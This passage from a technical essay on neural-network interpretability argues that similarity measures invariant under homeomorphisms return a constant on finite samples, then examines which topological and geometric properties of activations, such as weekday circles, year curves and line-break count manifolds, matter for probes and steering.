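Collecting more inputs solves this problem, although Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Invariance*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, describe exactly what a measure can then use. They call a quantity a maximal invariant if the allowed maps leave it unchanged and it differs between any two matrices that no allowed map connects. Every invariant function depends on the data only through this quantity. For invertible linear maps and an n × p matrix of rank p, it is

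P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

which projects onto the space that the columns of X span. CCA compares two such spaces. When p = n, the columns span the whole n-dimensional space, P is the identity matrix for every X, and no information remains.

### A map from any points to any others

Homeomorphisms are so flexible that using more inputs does not help. In *n-Transitivity of Certain Diffeomorphism Groups*, Michor and Vizman prove that for any n different points x₁, …, xₙ and any n different points y₁, …, yₙ in a connected manifold of dimension two or more, some diffeomorphism sends each xᵢ to yᵢ. The activation space of any layer with at least two neurons is such a manifold. The diffeomorphism can also leave everything outside a bounded region in place. Michor and Vizman describe this basic version as folklore and extend it to several smaller groups, including the diffeomorphisms that preserve volume.

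In the proof, the lists of n distinct points form a single space. This space is connected because, in two or more dimensions, the points can move around each other without colliding. For each point and each direction, there is a flow that pushes that point in that direction and barely moves the others. Combining these flows gives a diffeomorphism that carries a list to any other list close enough to it, so the lists reachable from any starting list form an open set. A connected space can't be divided into several non-overlapping open sets, so there is only one such set, and every list is reachable from every other.

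For activation spaces, a map of this kind can also be written down directly. Take two neurons, with coordinates u and v. First rotate the axes so that no two of the points xᵢ have the same u and no two of the points yᵢ do either. Only finitely many directions fail, so a suitable rotation exists. Then apply three shears:

1. (u, v) → (u, v + g(u)), where g is chosen so that the second coordinate of point i becomes i.
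2. (u, v) → (u + h(v), v), where h is chosen so that the first coordinate of point i becomes that of yᵢ.
3. (u, v) → (u, v + k(u)), where k is chosen so that the second coordinate of point i becomes that of yᵢ.

Rotating back puts every point on its target. Each of the functions g, h and k only has to take given values at n different numbers, so it can be a polynomial. Subtracting the same function undoes each shear, so all three shears are diffeomorphisms. They also preserve area, which is consistent with Michor and Vizman's result for volume-preserving maps. With more than two neurons, v becomes a vector and the construction is nearly the same.

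### One value for every pair of layers

The rows of an activation matrix are points, so the theorem applies to them. Suppose s is invariant under homeomorphisms. Let X and X\* be any two n × p matrices, and Y and Y\* any two n × q matrices, where p and q are at least 2 and no matrix has repeated rows.

1. By the theorem, some homeomorphism f gives f(X) = X\*.
2. Some homeomorphism g gives g(Y) = Y\*.
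3. By invariance, s(X, Y) = s(f(X), g(Y)) = s(X\*, Y\*).

For a given number of inputs and given widths, the measure therefore returns the same value for every pair of layers. This follows directly from Michor and Vizman's theorem, although they do not discuss similarity measures. The result still holds if the maps are restricted to ambient diffeomorphisms, or to those that preserve volume. If s is invariant only in its first argument, the same steps show that the score does not depend on X.

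Mutual information illustrates the result, since every invertible map preserves it. If n equally likely inputs all have different activation vectors in both layers, the mutual information between the layers is log n, whatever the networks compute. Shuffling the rows of Y does not change it either. The correction for chance by shuffling would thus put the threshold exactly at the observed score and leave a calibrated similarity of 0. (If the constant happened to be 1, the calibrated score would be 0/0.)

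The argument assumed distinct rows because a homeomorphism can neither merge two points nor split one. If inputs 3 and 8 have the same activation vector, they still share one after any homeomorphism. The maximal invariant here is the pattern of which inputs share a vector, and a measure could in principle use it. Real networks do produce such coincidences. In a language model, every occurrence of "the" has the same activations just after the token lookup, before any position information is added. One layer later, the surrounding text has usually made them different.

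However, a score that used this pattern would have to jump when two equal activation vectors became slightly different, and s can't jump if it is continuous in the entries of X and Y. Any matrix with repeated rows is a limit of matrices without them. Since s has the same value whenever neither matrix has repeated rows, it has that value at the limit too.

| Allowed maps | What remains of X | When nothing remains |
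|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal maps | XXᵀ, the dot products between inputs | never |
| Invertible linear maps | the space that the columns span | rank n, so p ≥ n |
| Homeomorphisms, one neuron | the order of the inputs, including ties, up to reversal | at most two inputs, all values distinct |
| Homeomorphisms, two or more neurons | which inputs coincide | all rows distinct |

### Layers with a single neuron

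With one neuron, the points lie on a line and cannot move around each other, so a homeomorphism of the line either preserves their order or reverses it. Lehmann and Romano show that only the order survives. If two lists of distinct numbers are in the same order, a continuous increasing function maps one to the other. One such function joins consecutive points with straight segments and continues with slope 1 beyond the ends. The maximal invariant under increasing maps is therefore the list of ranks. Allowing decreasing maps as well makes a ranking equivalent to its reverse.

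This is enough for a useful measure. Spearman's correlation between two neurons depends only on ranks, and reversing one neuron's ranking changes only the sign, so the absolute value is invariant under all homeomorphisms of the line. For example, if four inputs produce activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one neuron and 10, 11, 40 and 35 in another, the rank correlation is 0.8, and it stays 0.8 after cubing either neuron's activations. With ten inputs, a perfect score is also strong evidence of a relation, because two unrelated neurons would have the same or exactly opposite rankings with probability 2/10!, or about one in 1.8 million.

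One might hope to extend this to wide layers by ranking the inputs separately for each neuron. The resulting measure would ignore any increasing map applied to an individual neuron, but rotating the activations would change it. Adding invariance to rotations makes the measure constant again. To see why, let R replace u with φ(u), where φ is increasing, and leave v alone. Let S be the linear shear (u, v) → (u, v + u). Rotations and separate scaling of the neurons together generate every invertible linear map, including S. Now apply the inverse of S, then R, then S, then the inverse of R:

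(u, v) → (u, v − u) → (φ(u), v − u) → (φ(u), v − u + φ(u)) → (u, v + φ(u) − u)

The result is a non-linear shear with g(u) = φ(u) − u. Repeating these steps gives enough shears to move any n distinct points to any n distinct positions. A measure for wide layers can be invariant to rotations or to increasing maps of individual neurons, but if it is invariant to both, it returns the same value for all layers with distinct rows.

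### Scrambling the corners of a cube

The twist of four points in the plane lowered most standard scores only partway, but in three dimensions a homeomorphism can lower them to their minimum. Suppose eight inputs produce activations at the corners (a, b, c) of a cube, where each entry is 1 or −1, and a homeomorphism sends each corner to (ab, bc, abc).

| Before (X) | After (Y) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
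| (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |

The corners all have different images, so by the theorem some homeomorphism of the whole space maps each corner to its image. Every column of X is uncorrelated with every column of Y. For instance, the product of a and ab is b, which averages to zero over the eight corners. So YᵀX is the zero matrix, and linear CKA and all three canonical correlations are 0. The normalised squared Procrustes distance is 2, its maximum. Mutual k-NN with k = 3 is also 0, because no two corners that share an edge before the map share one after it.

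We can still recover a, b and c from Y. For example, the product of the last two new coordinates is bc · abc = a. But a linear decoder applied to Y can no longer predict a, b or c at all.

The result for RBF CKA depends on the bandwidth σ. Two corners that differ in d coordinates have kernel value q^d, where q = exp(−2/σ²). The eigenvectors of the kernel table are the constant function and the seven products a, b, c, ab, bc, ac and abc. Up to a common factor, a product of k coordinates has eigenvalue r^k, where r = (1 − q)/(1 + q). The kernel table for Y has the same eigenvectors, but now k counts the new coordinates:

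| Product | a | b | c | ab | bc | ac | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old coordinates needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| New coordinates needed | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Centring removes the constant function. The overlap of the two tables is then the sum of r raised to the total of each column, 4r³ + 3r⁴, and the squared size of each table is 3r² + 3r⁴ + r⁶. Dividing gives

RBF CKA = (4r + 3r²) / (3 + 3r² + r⁴)

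This score is close to 0 when σ is large and approaches 1 as σ shrinks, passing 0.72 at σ ≈ 1.35. Kornblith and colleagues tried bandwidths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance in their Transformer experiment. On the cube, these bandwidths would give scores of 1.00, 0.87 and 0.28 for the same pair of matrices. With a very narrow kernel, the score depends only on whether the points are distinct, which is exactly what a homeomorphism preserves.

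### Limiting or measuring the distortion

The twist and the cube map both change distances a great deal, so we might require invariance only under maps that change them less. Define the distortion of a map as the largest factor by which it stretches any distance, divided by the smallest such factor. Rotations and uniform scaling have distortion 1. Suppose a measure is invariant under every homeomorphism with distortion at most, say, 1.05, but not necessarily under others.

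This measure is still constant on matrices with distinct rows, provided the layers have at least two neurons. A map can move one activation vector by 1% of the distance to its nearest neighbour, with the displacement tapering linearly to zero at that distance. The map leaves every other recorded point in place and changes no distance in the space by more than 1%. Its distortion is about 1.02, so the score stays the same. A series of such small steps can turn any matrix with distinct rows into any other, so all of these matrices get the same score. *Structure and regularity of group actions on one-manifolds* (Kim and Koberda, 2021) uses a general form of this fact, that the maps near the identity generate a whole connected group of diffeomorphisms.

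Maps with limited distortion do not form a group, because composing two maps of distortion 1.05 can give one of distortion 1.1. Limiting distortion therefore helps only if the measure changes slowly as distortion grows, rather than being exactly invariant. "Close enough to count as the same" is then not an equivalence relation, because many negligible differences can add up to a large one. The method in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* also does not apply, since it requires a group of distance-preserving maps.

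Another option is to score how much distortion is needed, instead of asking whether some map exists. Each pair of inputs has a ratio, its distance in Y divided by its distance in X, and the distortion factor is the largest ratio divided by the smallest. This factor is 2 for the four-point example, because two sides of the square stretch by √2 and the diagonals shrink by √2. It is 3 for the cube. The logarithm of the factor behaves like a distance, since it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

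But it is 0 only when all the ratios are equal, which means the two layers differ only by a rotation or reflection, a shift and a uniform scaling. It has the same invariances as normalised Procrustes, so it is no longer invariant to homeomorphisms in general. It is also fragile because it depends on only two ratios. If two nearly identical photographs are 0.001 apart in one layer and 1 apart in the other, that pair alone can raise the factor a thousandfold.

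The factor is also only a lower bound on the distortion of a map of the whole space. If the angle of the twist falls linearly to zero, the twist stretches some short segments about 6.4-fold and shrinks others by as much, so its distortion is about 41. Another homeomorphism may move the four points in the same way with less distortion, but its distortion can't be less than 2.

A researcher can also limit the flexibility of the maps without referring to distances. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), which concerns training a student network to match a teacher network's representation, recommends a low-capacity map between them. A deep network as the map could produce the teacher's structure from an unrelated student, and the comparison would then measure the map's capacity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for causal abstraction,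 a method that matches networks to algorithms. Limiting capacity makes the comparison informative again, but the answer then depends on which maps the researcher allows.

### Infinitely many inputs

The constancy argument uses finite samples, so it might not apply to a comparison of whole distributions of activations. But an infinite number of inputs is not enough by itself to rule it out. *From Homogeneity to Discrete Homogeneity* (Chatyrko and Karassev, 2024) surveys results on which sets of points homeomorphisms can rearrange. In Euclidean spaces of two or more dimensions, any one-to-one pairing of two infinite sets extends to a homeomorphism of the whole space, as long as the points of each set do not accumulate anywhere. A homeomorphism of the plane could therefore rearrange the points with whole-number coordinates in any way.

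Continuity begins to matter when activations accumulate around a point, as they must when infinitely many different ones lie in a bounded region. If the activations for two sequences of inputs approach the same point in one layer but different points in another, no continuous map can take the first layer to the second. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) rotates the activations of inputs that share a particular most probable label, and uses sequences of inputs to prove that no continuous map relates the original and changed representations.

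For continuous networks, though, even a comparison over all possible inputs may be uninformative. Suppose the inputs form a closed and bounded set, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and two representations φ and ψ are both continuous and one-to-one on it. A continuous one-to-one map on such a set always has a continuous inverse, so the map from φ(input) to ψ(input) is a homeomorphism between the two occupied sets. A measure that is invariant under all homeomorphisms between occupied sets would therefore give φ and ψ the same score as φ and itself, even if one network is trained and the other is random.

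Two layers can still differ in two ways. One may merge inputs that the other keeps apart, or their occupied sets may sit differently inside their activation spaces. Chatyrko and Karassev give an example of the second difference with three parallel lines in the plane. Swapping the middle line with an outer one is a homeomorphism of the lines themselves, but it doesn't extend to a homeomorphism of the plane, because the middle line separates the other two. A measure that is invariant only under homeomorphisms of the whole space could detect this swap.

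Researchers still have to estimate such properties from a finite sample of activations. An exactly invariant estimator would return the same number for every sample of n distinct activations, so it could not converge to different answers for different shapes. Any working estimator must therefore give up exact invariance at every sample size, typically by using distances between points, which homeomorphisms can change.

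## Which properties of activations survive a homeomorphism

On a finite sample, a homeomorphism of a layer with two or more neurons is only guaranteed to preserve which inputs share an activation vector. More survives in the set of all activation vectors that the layer would produce over a continuous range of inputs, such as photographs of a cup from every angle. A homeomorphism can bend and stretch this set, but it preserves the number of pieces and holes, the dimension and a few other properties.

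Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why these properties might also describe what a network represents. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the hues on a colour wheel. Suppose each value has its own direction in activation space, and the direction changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is also compact (here, closed and bounded), this correspondence is a homeomorphism. The colour wheel should then appear in the activations as a loop, and the years of a century as a curve with two ends, however much they bend.

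### Pieces, holes and dimension

A homeomorphism preserves the number of connected pieces in a set of activations. It cannot split a connected piece because it is continuous, and it cannot join separate pieces because its inverse is also continuous. If a layer's activations for cats and dogs form two pieces, they still form two after any homeomorphism. ReLU is not a homeomorphism, and it can merge two pieces because it maps all negative activations to 0.

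The Betti numbers count pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, in that order. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle, (1, 0, 1) for the surface of a ball and (1, 2, 1) for the surface of a doughnut, which has one loop around the hole and another around the tube. Homeomorphisms preserve these numbers. For example, if a loop can shrink to a point without leaving the occupied set, the map carries every stage of the shrinking along, so the loop's image can shrink too. Applying the same argument to the inverse shows that a loop that can't shrink has an image that can't shrink either.

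Two sets with equal Betti numbers need not be homeomorphic. The letters Y and I both have one piece and no holes, but removing the centre of the Y leaves three pieces, while removing any point from the I leaves at most two. A homeomorphism would preserve the number of pieces left after removing a point, so there is none between Y and I.

Removing a point also distinguishes a line from a plane, because the line splits into two pieces while the plane stays connected. In 1911, L. E. J. Brouwer proved the general result that Euclidean spaces of different dimensions are never homeomorphic. The result depends on the map being both continuous and one-to-one. A continuous curve can fill a square if it visits some points more than once, and a discontinuous map can pair the points of a line with those of a square one to one.

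A homeomorphism preserves compactness but need not preserve boundedness. For instance, tanh is a homeomorphism from the real line, which is unbounded, onto the bounded open interval (−1, 1). No homeomorphism maps the line onto the closed interval [−1, 1], because that interval is compact and the line is not.

Homeomorphisms also preserve convergence. If the activations for a series of less and less blurred photographs approach those for the sharp one, they still do after a homeomorphism is applied, but the speed can change. For example, cubing turns distances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from a limit at 0 into 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512.

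### What a continuous readout can recover

If a continuous function can compute a feature from the activations, another can compute it after a homeomorphism. Let r be the original function, x the activation vector and h the homeomorphism. Then r ∘ h⁻¹ computes the same feature from h(x), because r(h⁻¹(h(x))) = r(x), and it is continuous because r and h⁻¹ are.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies even to random networks. If a random network is continuous and merges no two inputs in a compact set, it has a continuous inverse on that set, so every continuous feature of the input has a continuous readout. The existence of a continuous readout is therefore mostly evidence that the layer has not merged inputs that the feature distinguishes.

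Topology rules out some readouts. A continuous readout can output exactly 1 for one class and exactly 0 for another only if no connected piece of the occupied set contains members of both. Any continuous readout that maps each position on a loop to a single number gives the same number to some pair of opposite points. This is because the readout at a point minus the readout at the opposite point changes sign as the point moves halfway around the loop, so the difference must be zero somewhere along the way. A continuous network therefore cannot encode every hue on the colour wheel unambiguously in one output neuron, but two neurons are enough, because they can output the cosine and sine of the angle.

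### What a homeomorphism can destroy

The table shows which properties survive each of the larger sets of maps. "No" means some map in the set destroys or changes the property.

| Property | Orthogonal maps | Affine maps | Diffeomorphisms | Homeomorphisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, angles, nearest neighbours, curvature | yes | no | no | no |
| Variances along the principal components | yes | no | no | no |
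| Straight feature directions, linear separability, convexity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the centred activation matrix | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative density of activations | yes | yes | no | no |
| Having tangents, fractal dimension | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pieces, holes, topological dimension, compactness, convergence, continuous readability | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A feature direction is a vector whose addition changes the feature in the same way at every point. Adding 1 to a neuron's activation takes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. After cubing, the corresponding changes are from 0 to 1 and from 8 to 27. These require adding 1 and 19, so no single vector produces both.

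A homeomorphism can destroy convexity, the property that the line segment between any two points of a set stays inside the set. For example, it can bend a disc into a crescent, and the average of the crescent's two tips lies outside the crescent. The average activation of a class may then be a vector that no input produces.

A homeomorphism can change rank, curvature and density just as easily. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line, so their centred matrix has rank 1. The shear (u, v) → (u, v + u²) moves them to (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 6), which do not lie on a line, so the rank becomes 2. The same shear bends the line through the original points into a parabola, which has curvature and needs two principal components. Cubing changes density: if activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of them lie below 0.5 before cubing and half lie below 0.125 afterwards.

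Fractal dimension survives smooth maps but not all homeomorphisms, as the Koch curve shows. Its construction starts with a straight segment and repeatedly replaces the middle third of every segment with two sides of an equilateral triangle. The limit consists of four copies of itself at one third of the scale, so its fractal dimension d satisfies 3^d = 4, which makes d about 1.26. Its length is infinite. Some homeomorphism of the plane carries the original segment onto the curve, and both have topological dimension 1.

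### A label that becomes an exclusive-or

After the twist of the plane that swapped C and D, a linear decoder could no longer separate the positive inputs, A and C, from the negative ones, B and D. The positive inputs are now at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign, which is the exclusive-or pattern.

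No linear readout w₁u + w₂v + b can separate these classes. Its values at the two positive points sum to 2b, as do its values at the two negative points, so separating the classes would require both 2b > 0 and 2b < 0. The product uv, however, determines the label.

A homeomorphism that distorts the activations more may require a more complicated readout. In the cube example, where (a, b, c) became (ab, bc, abc), recovering b requires the product of all three new coordinates, and no quadratic function can separate its two values. With more inputs and neurons, the polynomial degree required can be arbitrarily high.

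### Maps with less freedom, and the role of extra dimensions

A diffeomorphism cannot turn a smooth curve into a Koch curve, because near any point it acts almost like an invertible linear map. It preserves fractal dimension, and a curve with a tangent at every point still has one afterwards.

Maps of bounded distortion can destroy tangents by introducing corners, but they preserve fractal dimension and whether a curve has finite length. They also approximately preserve neighbours. If the distortion is D, and one input is more than D times as far from a given input as another is, it stays further away. With a distortion of 1.5, for example, an input at distance 4 stays further away than one at distance 2, but one at distance 2.5 may not.

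Only ambient homeomorphisms are sure to preserve knotting and linking, as the two interlocked circles showed.

Enough extra neurons remove even this constraint. Suppose h is a homeomorphism from a compact set K in a space of m neurons to a set L in a space of n neurons. Place both in a space of m + n neurons, with K at the points (x, 0) and L at the points (0, y). Since K and L are compact, h extends to a continuous map F from the whole first space to the second, and h⁻¹ extends to a continuous map G in the other direction. Neither extension has to be one-to-one. Two shears then carry K onto L:

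(x, 0) → (x, F(x)) = (x, h(x)) → (x − G(h(x)), h(x)) = (0, h(x))

Each shear is a homeomorphism of the whole space, because subtracting the same function undoes it. So doubling a layer's width with silent neurons is enough to untie any compact set, however it is knotted or linked. The curves researchers find in language models mostly lie in a few dimensions out of thousands, so knotting is unlikely to matter for them.

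### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Several common interpretability tools rely on properties that a homeomorphism can destroy. A linear probe predicts a property of the input from a linear function of the activations, so it requires that property to vary along a straight direction. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the activations to change a model's behaviour, so it requires the same direction to work everywhere. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

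Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which families of probes are stable under changes of coordinates. A family is stable if, for every probe in it and every allowed change, the family also contains a probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates. They prove that, among families built from a finite number of continuous functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree (and the family containing only zero) are stable under all affine maps. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-1 case.

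If a family of polynomials has bounded degree and is stable under all homeomorphisms, it contains only constant functions. Cubing one neuron's activation is a homeomorphism, and it turns a polynomial of degree 3 in that neuron into one of degree 9, so no positive bound on the degree can hold. The family of all continuous functions is stable, but Lee and Kondor reject it as far too expressive, because a probe's success might then reflect its own capacity rather than the representation.

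On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that a simple quadratic probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than a linear one across several sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. The score was the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. A linear probe's failure therefore does not show that the information is absent from the activations.

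A successful linear probe also needs careful interpretation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a fixed random map and then a small ReLU network. With about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, even when the network was untrained. At 1,024 neurons, the hidden variables linearly explained only about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations. In networks trained to output the variables, the share was 78%, or 99% with a strong penalty on large weights. The untrained network's activations formed a curved saddle, while those of the network trained with the penalty formed a flat sheet. Linear decodability, explained variance and curvature are thus separate geometric properties, and the first is easy to achieve in a wide layer. *Why Linear Interpretability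 Works* (2026) instead attributes the success of linear methods to architectural constraints.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curved set. A small group of directions can together span the whole curve, or many directions can "tile" it, each covering one stretch. Trained SAEs mixed the two, with many redundant directions covering parts of the same curve. A homeomorphism preserves which stretches overlap, but it can bend the curve so that the old directions no longer describe those stretches. Bhalla and colleagues warn that calling these curves "manifolds" is partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

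### Circles of weekdays and months

The best-known candidate for a topological feature in language models is the circle of weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension by grouping similar SAE directions and examining the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, this revealed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. The search also found circles of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

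They also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on two statistical tests. One checks whether some rotation splits the feature into independent parts, and the other checks whether it is a mixture of features that never occur together. The groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as features that are hard to split in either way.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The prompts covered 49 combinations of weekday and duration, and 144 of month and duration.

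| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the task, so the circles alone are not enough to do it. In the two larger models, a linear probe located the circle within the first five principal components. The intervention moved the activation to another weekday's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the output towards the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer's activation.

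The position on the circle therefore affects the answer, but the model may not do its arithmetic by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Copying the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition question made the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too large. A circle for the answer month appeared only in layers 22 to 25. These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the circle encodes the month named in the question and the model computes the sum using other coordinates.

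### A loop or seven separate states

The average activations for the seven days of the week are separate points, so they do not form a loop in the topological sense. A homeomorphism of the activation space can move them to any seven distinct positions, for example putting Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Their circular order is a topological property only if activations also fill the arcs between them, because a homeomorphism between complete loops either preserves the order around the loop or reverses it.

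Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the circles they found have no points between adjacent days. They therefore tested phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B. The early phrases shifted towards Sunday and the late phrases towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it. Explicit clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed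 the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days did not fill the arcs either. As prompts became less certain, activations moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's line. Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that common shift left seven distinct clusters.

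If the occupied set is seven separate spokes, it has seven pieces and no loop. The spokes' circular arrangement then depends on distances, so a homeomorphism can destroy it. The evidence is inconclusive, partly because Gupta and colleagues also relied on a sensitivity measure whose link to naturally occurring activations is still uncertain. They also note that weekdays are discrete. Colours may be a better candidate for a true loop, since hue varies continuously.

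### Topology and distance in representation manifolds

Modell and colleagues test topology and distance separately. They took GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, joined each to its ten nearest neighbours and measured positions along the resulting network. The order of these positions had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the order of the years, as one would expect if the activations form a curve homeomorphic to a timeline. (The test itself uses distances to find neighbours, so it is not invariant under homeomorphisms.)

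The distances closely matched those on a timeline that places each year at log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. On this timeline, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. A timeline with evenly spaced years did not fit, but it is homeomorphic to the logarithmic one, so no topological test could have shown which of the two the model uses.

Modell and colleagues also give a condition under which distances along the curve match distances between feature values, up to a constant factor. For nearby values, the cosine similarity between their directions must fall smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows. In text embeddings from an OpenAI model, the match was good for dates of the year and weaker for colours.

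Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both the shape and the distances from word statistics. They assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. For a simple word-embedding model, the coordinates of each month are then pairs of cosines and sines of the time of year x, scaled to run from −1 to 1:

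a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

When the association between months decays exponentially over a characteristic time σ, the amplitude of the nth pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²) in the limit of many evenly spaced words. The first pair gives a circle, and the later pairs add ripples. With σ = 1, the second pair has about half the amplitude of the first. Changing σ alters the ripples but not the topology, which depends on whether the concept repeats. A sequence with a beginning and an end, such as historical years, gives an open curve.

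The circle of months persisted when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing the names of two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. Such circles may therefore reflect the training text more than a particular network's algorithm.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for different answers and through its average output probabilities. They then compared the distances between answers in the two spaces.

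| Concept | Correlation using distances along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering the activation along the curve moved the output through the intermediate answers in order. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent answers and sometimes favoured unrelated words. This is direct evidence that adding a fixed vector can fail on a curved set. Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth transitions for weekdays depend on steering at a layer close to the output. At layer 2, the same kind of steering produced sudden steps from one day to the next. So even a close match between distances does not show that the points between the averages represent anything.

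### How the shape of a curve does the computing

An Anthropic study of line breaks gives the clearest example of how geometry can matter beyond topology. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line ends in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the line has so far, compare that number with the line width and check whether the next word fits.

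A linear probe predicts the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that requires six principal components to capture 95% of its variance. Topologically, this curve is just an interval. Replacing the count within these six dimensions changed the model's predictions of line breaks accordingly.

The extra dimensions allow a comparison that a straight line would not. Certain attention heads, the parts of the model that compare tokens with one another, apply one linear map to the count and another to the line width, then take the dot product. These maps rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product largest when the line is nearly full. If count and width both lay along straight rays from the origin, their dot product would grow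 with the product of the two numbers and would not peak when they matched.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a single plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When tokens in real text were scored using this plane, a random line break ranked above a random other token 91% of the time.

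Straightening the count curve would preserve every topological property, but it would break this mechanism unless the later weights also changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that supervising a model's character count with an evenly spaced line led to an average line-breaking error of 8.4 characters, compared with 7.3 for an idealised helix. A helix with two ends is homeomorphic to a straight line segment, so topology cannot explain the difference. Shape may not fully explain it either, because the two versions also supervised different subspaces. Training directly on the task gave a lower error than either, at 4.6 characters.

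### Which kind of property matters

The argument for comparing topology is that exact distances are partly accidental. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) argue that once a brain or network can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart adds little, and that very small distances are mostly noise. They therefore set distances below a threshold l to 0 and distances above a threshold u to 1, and scale those in between linearly. If l = 1 and u = 3, distances of 0.5, 2 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1. In simulations and brain scans, measures of this kind were robust to noise and individual differences, and could still identify particular network layers and brain regions.

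But some homeomorphisms change these measures, so they are not strictly topological. They depend on which distances fall below the thresholds, and even a stretch along one axis can change that. Their success supports ignoring some differences in distance, but not all of them.

A linear probe or a single attention head can perform only a limited set of operations, so what it can extract from activations depends on their geometry, including directions, angles and curvature. Topology determines what any continuous network could extract, however many layers it had. The choice between geometric and topological measures therefore depends partly on whether we want to know what the existing network does with its activations or what some other network could do with them.

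For the first purpose, topology leaves out too much. Claude's character counts and GPT-2's years both form an interval topologically, and so would numbers along a straight line, but the line-break mechanism would fail if the character counts lay on a straight line. Topology is more informative when a computation merges inputs or changes the shape of the set that the activations occupy, as in the month arithmetic that Feucht and colleagues studied. The sums 9 and 21 are still distinct at layer 18, but both lead to September in the output. Mapping a number line to a repeating calendar merges points, so the map can't be a homeomorphism.

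## Measuring topology from a finite sample, and what it shows across layers

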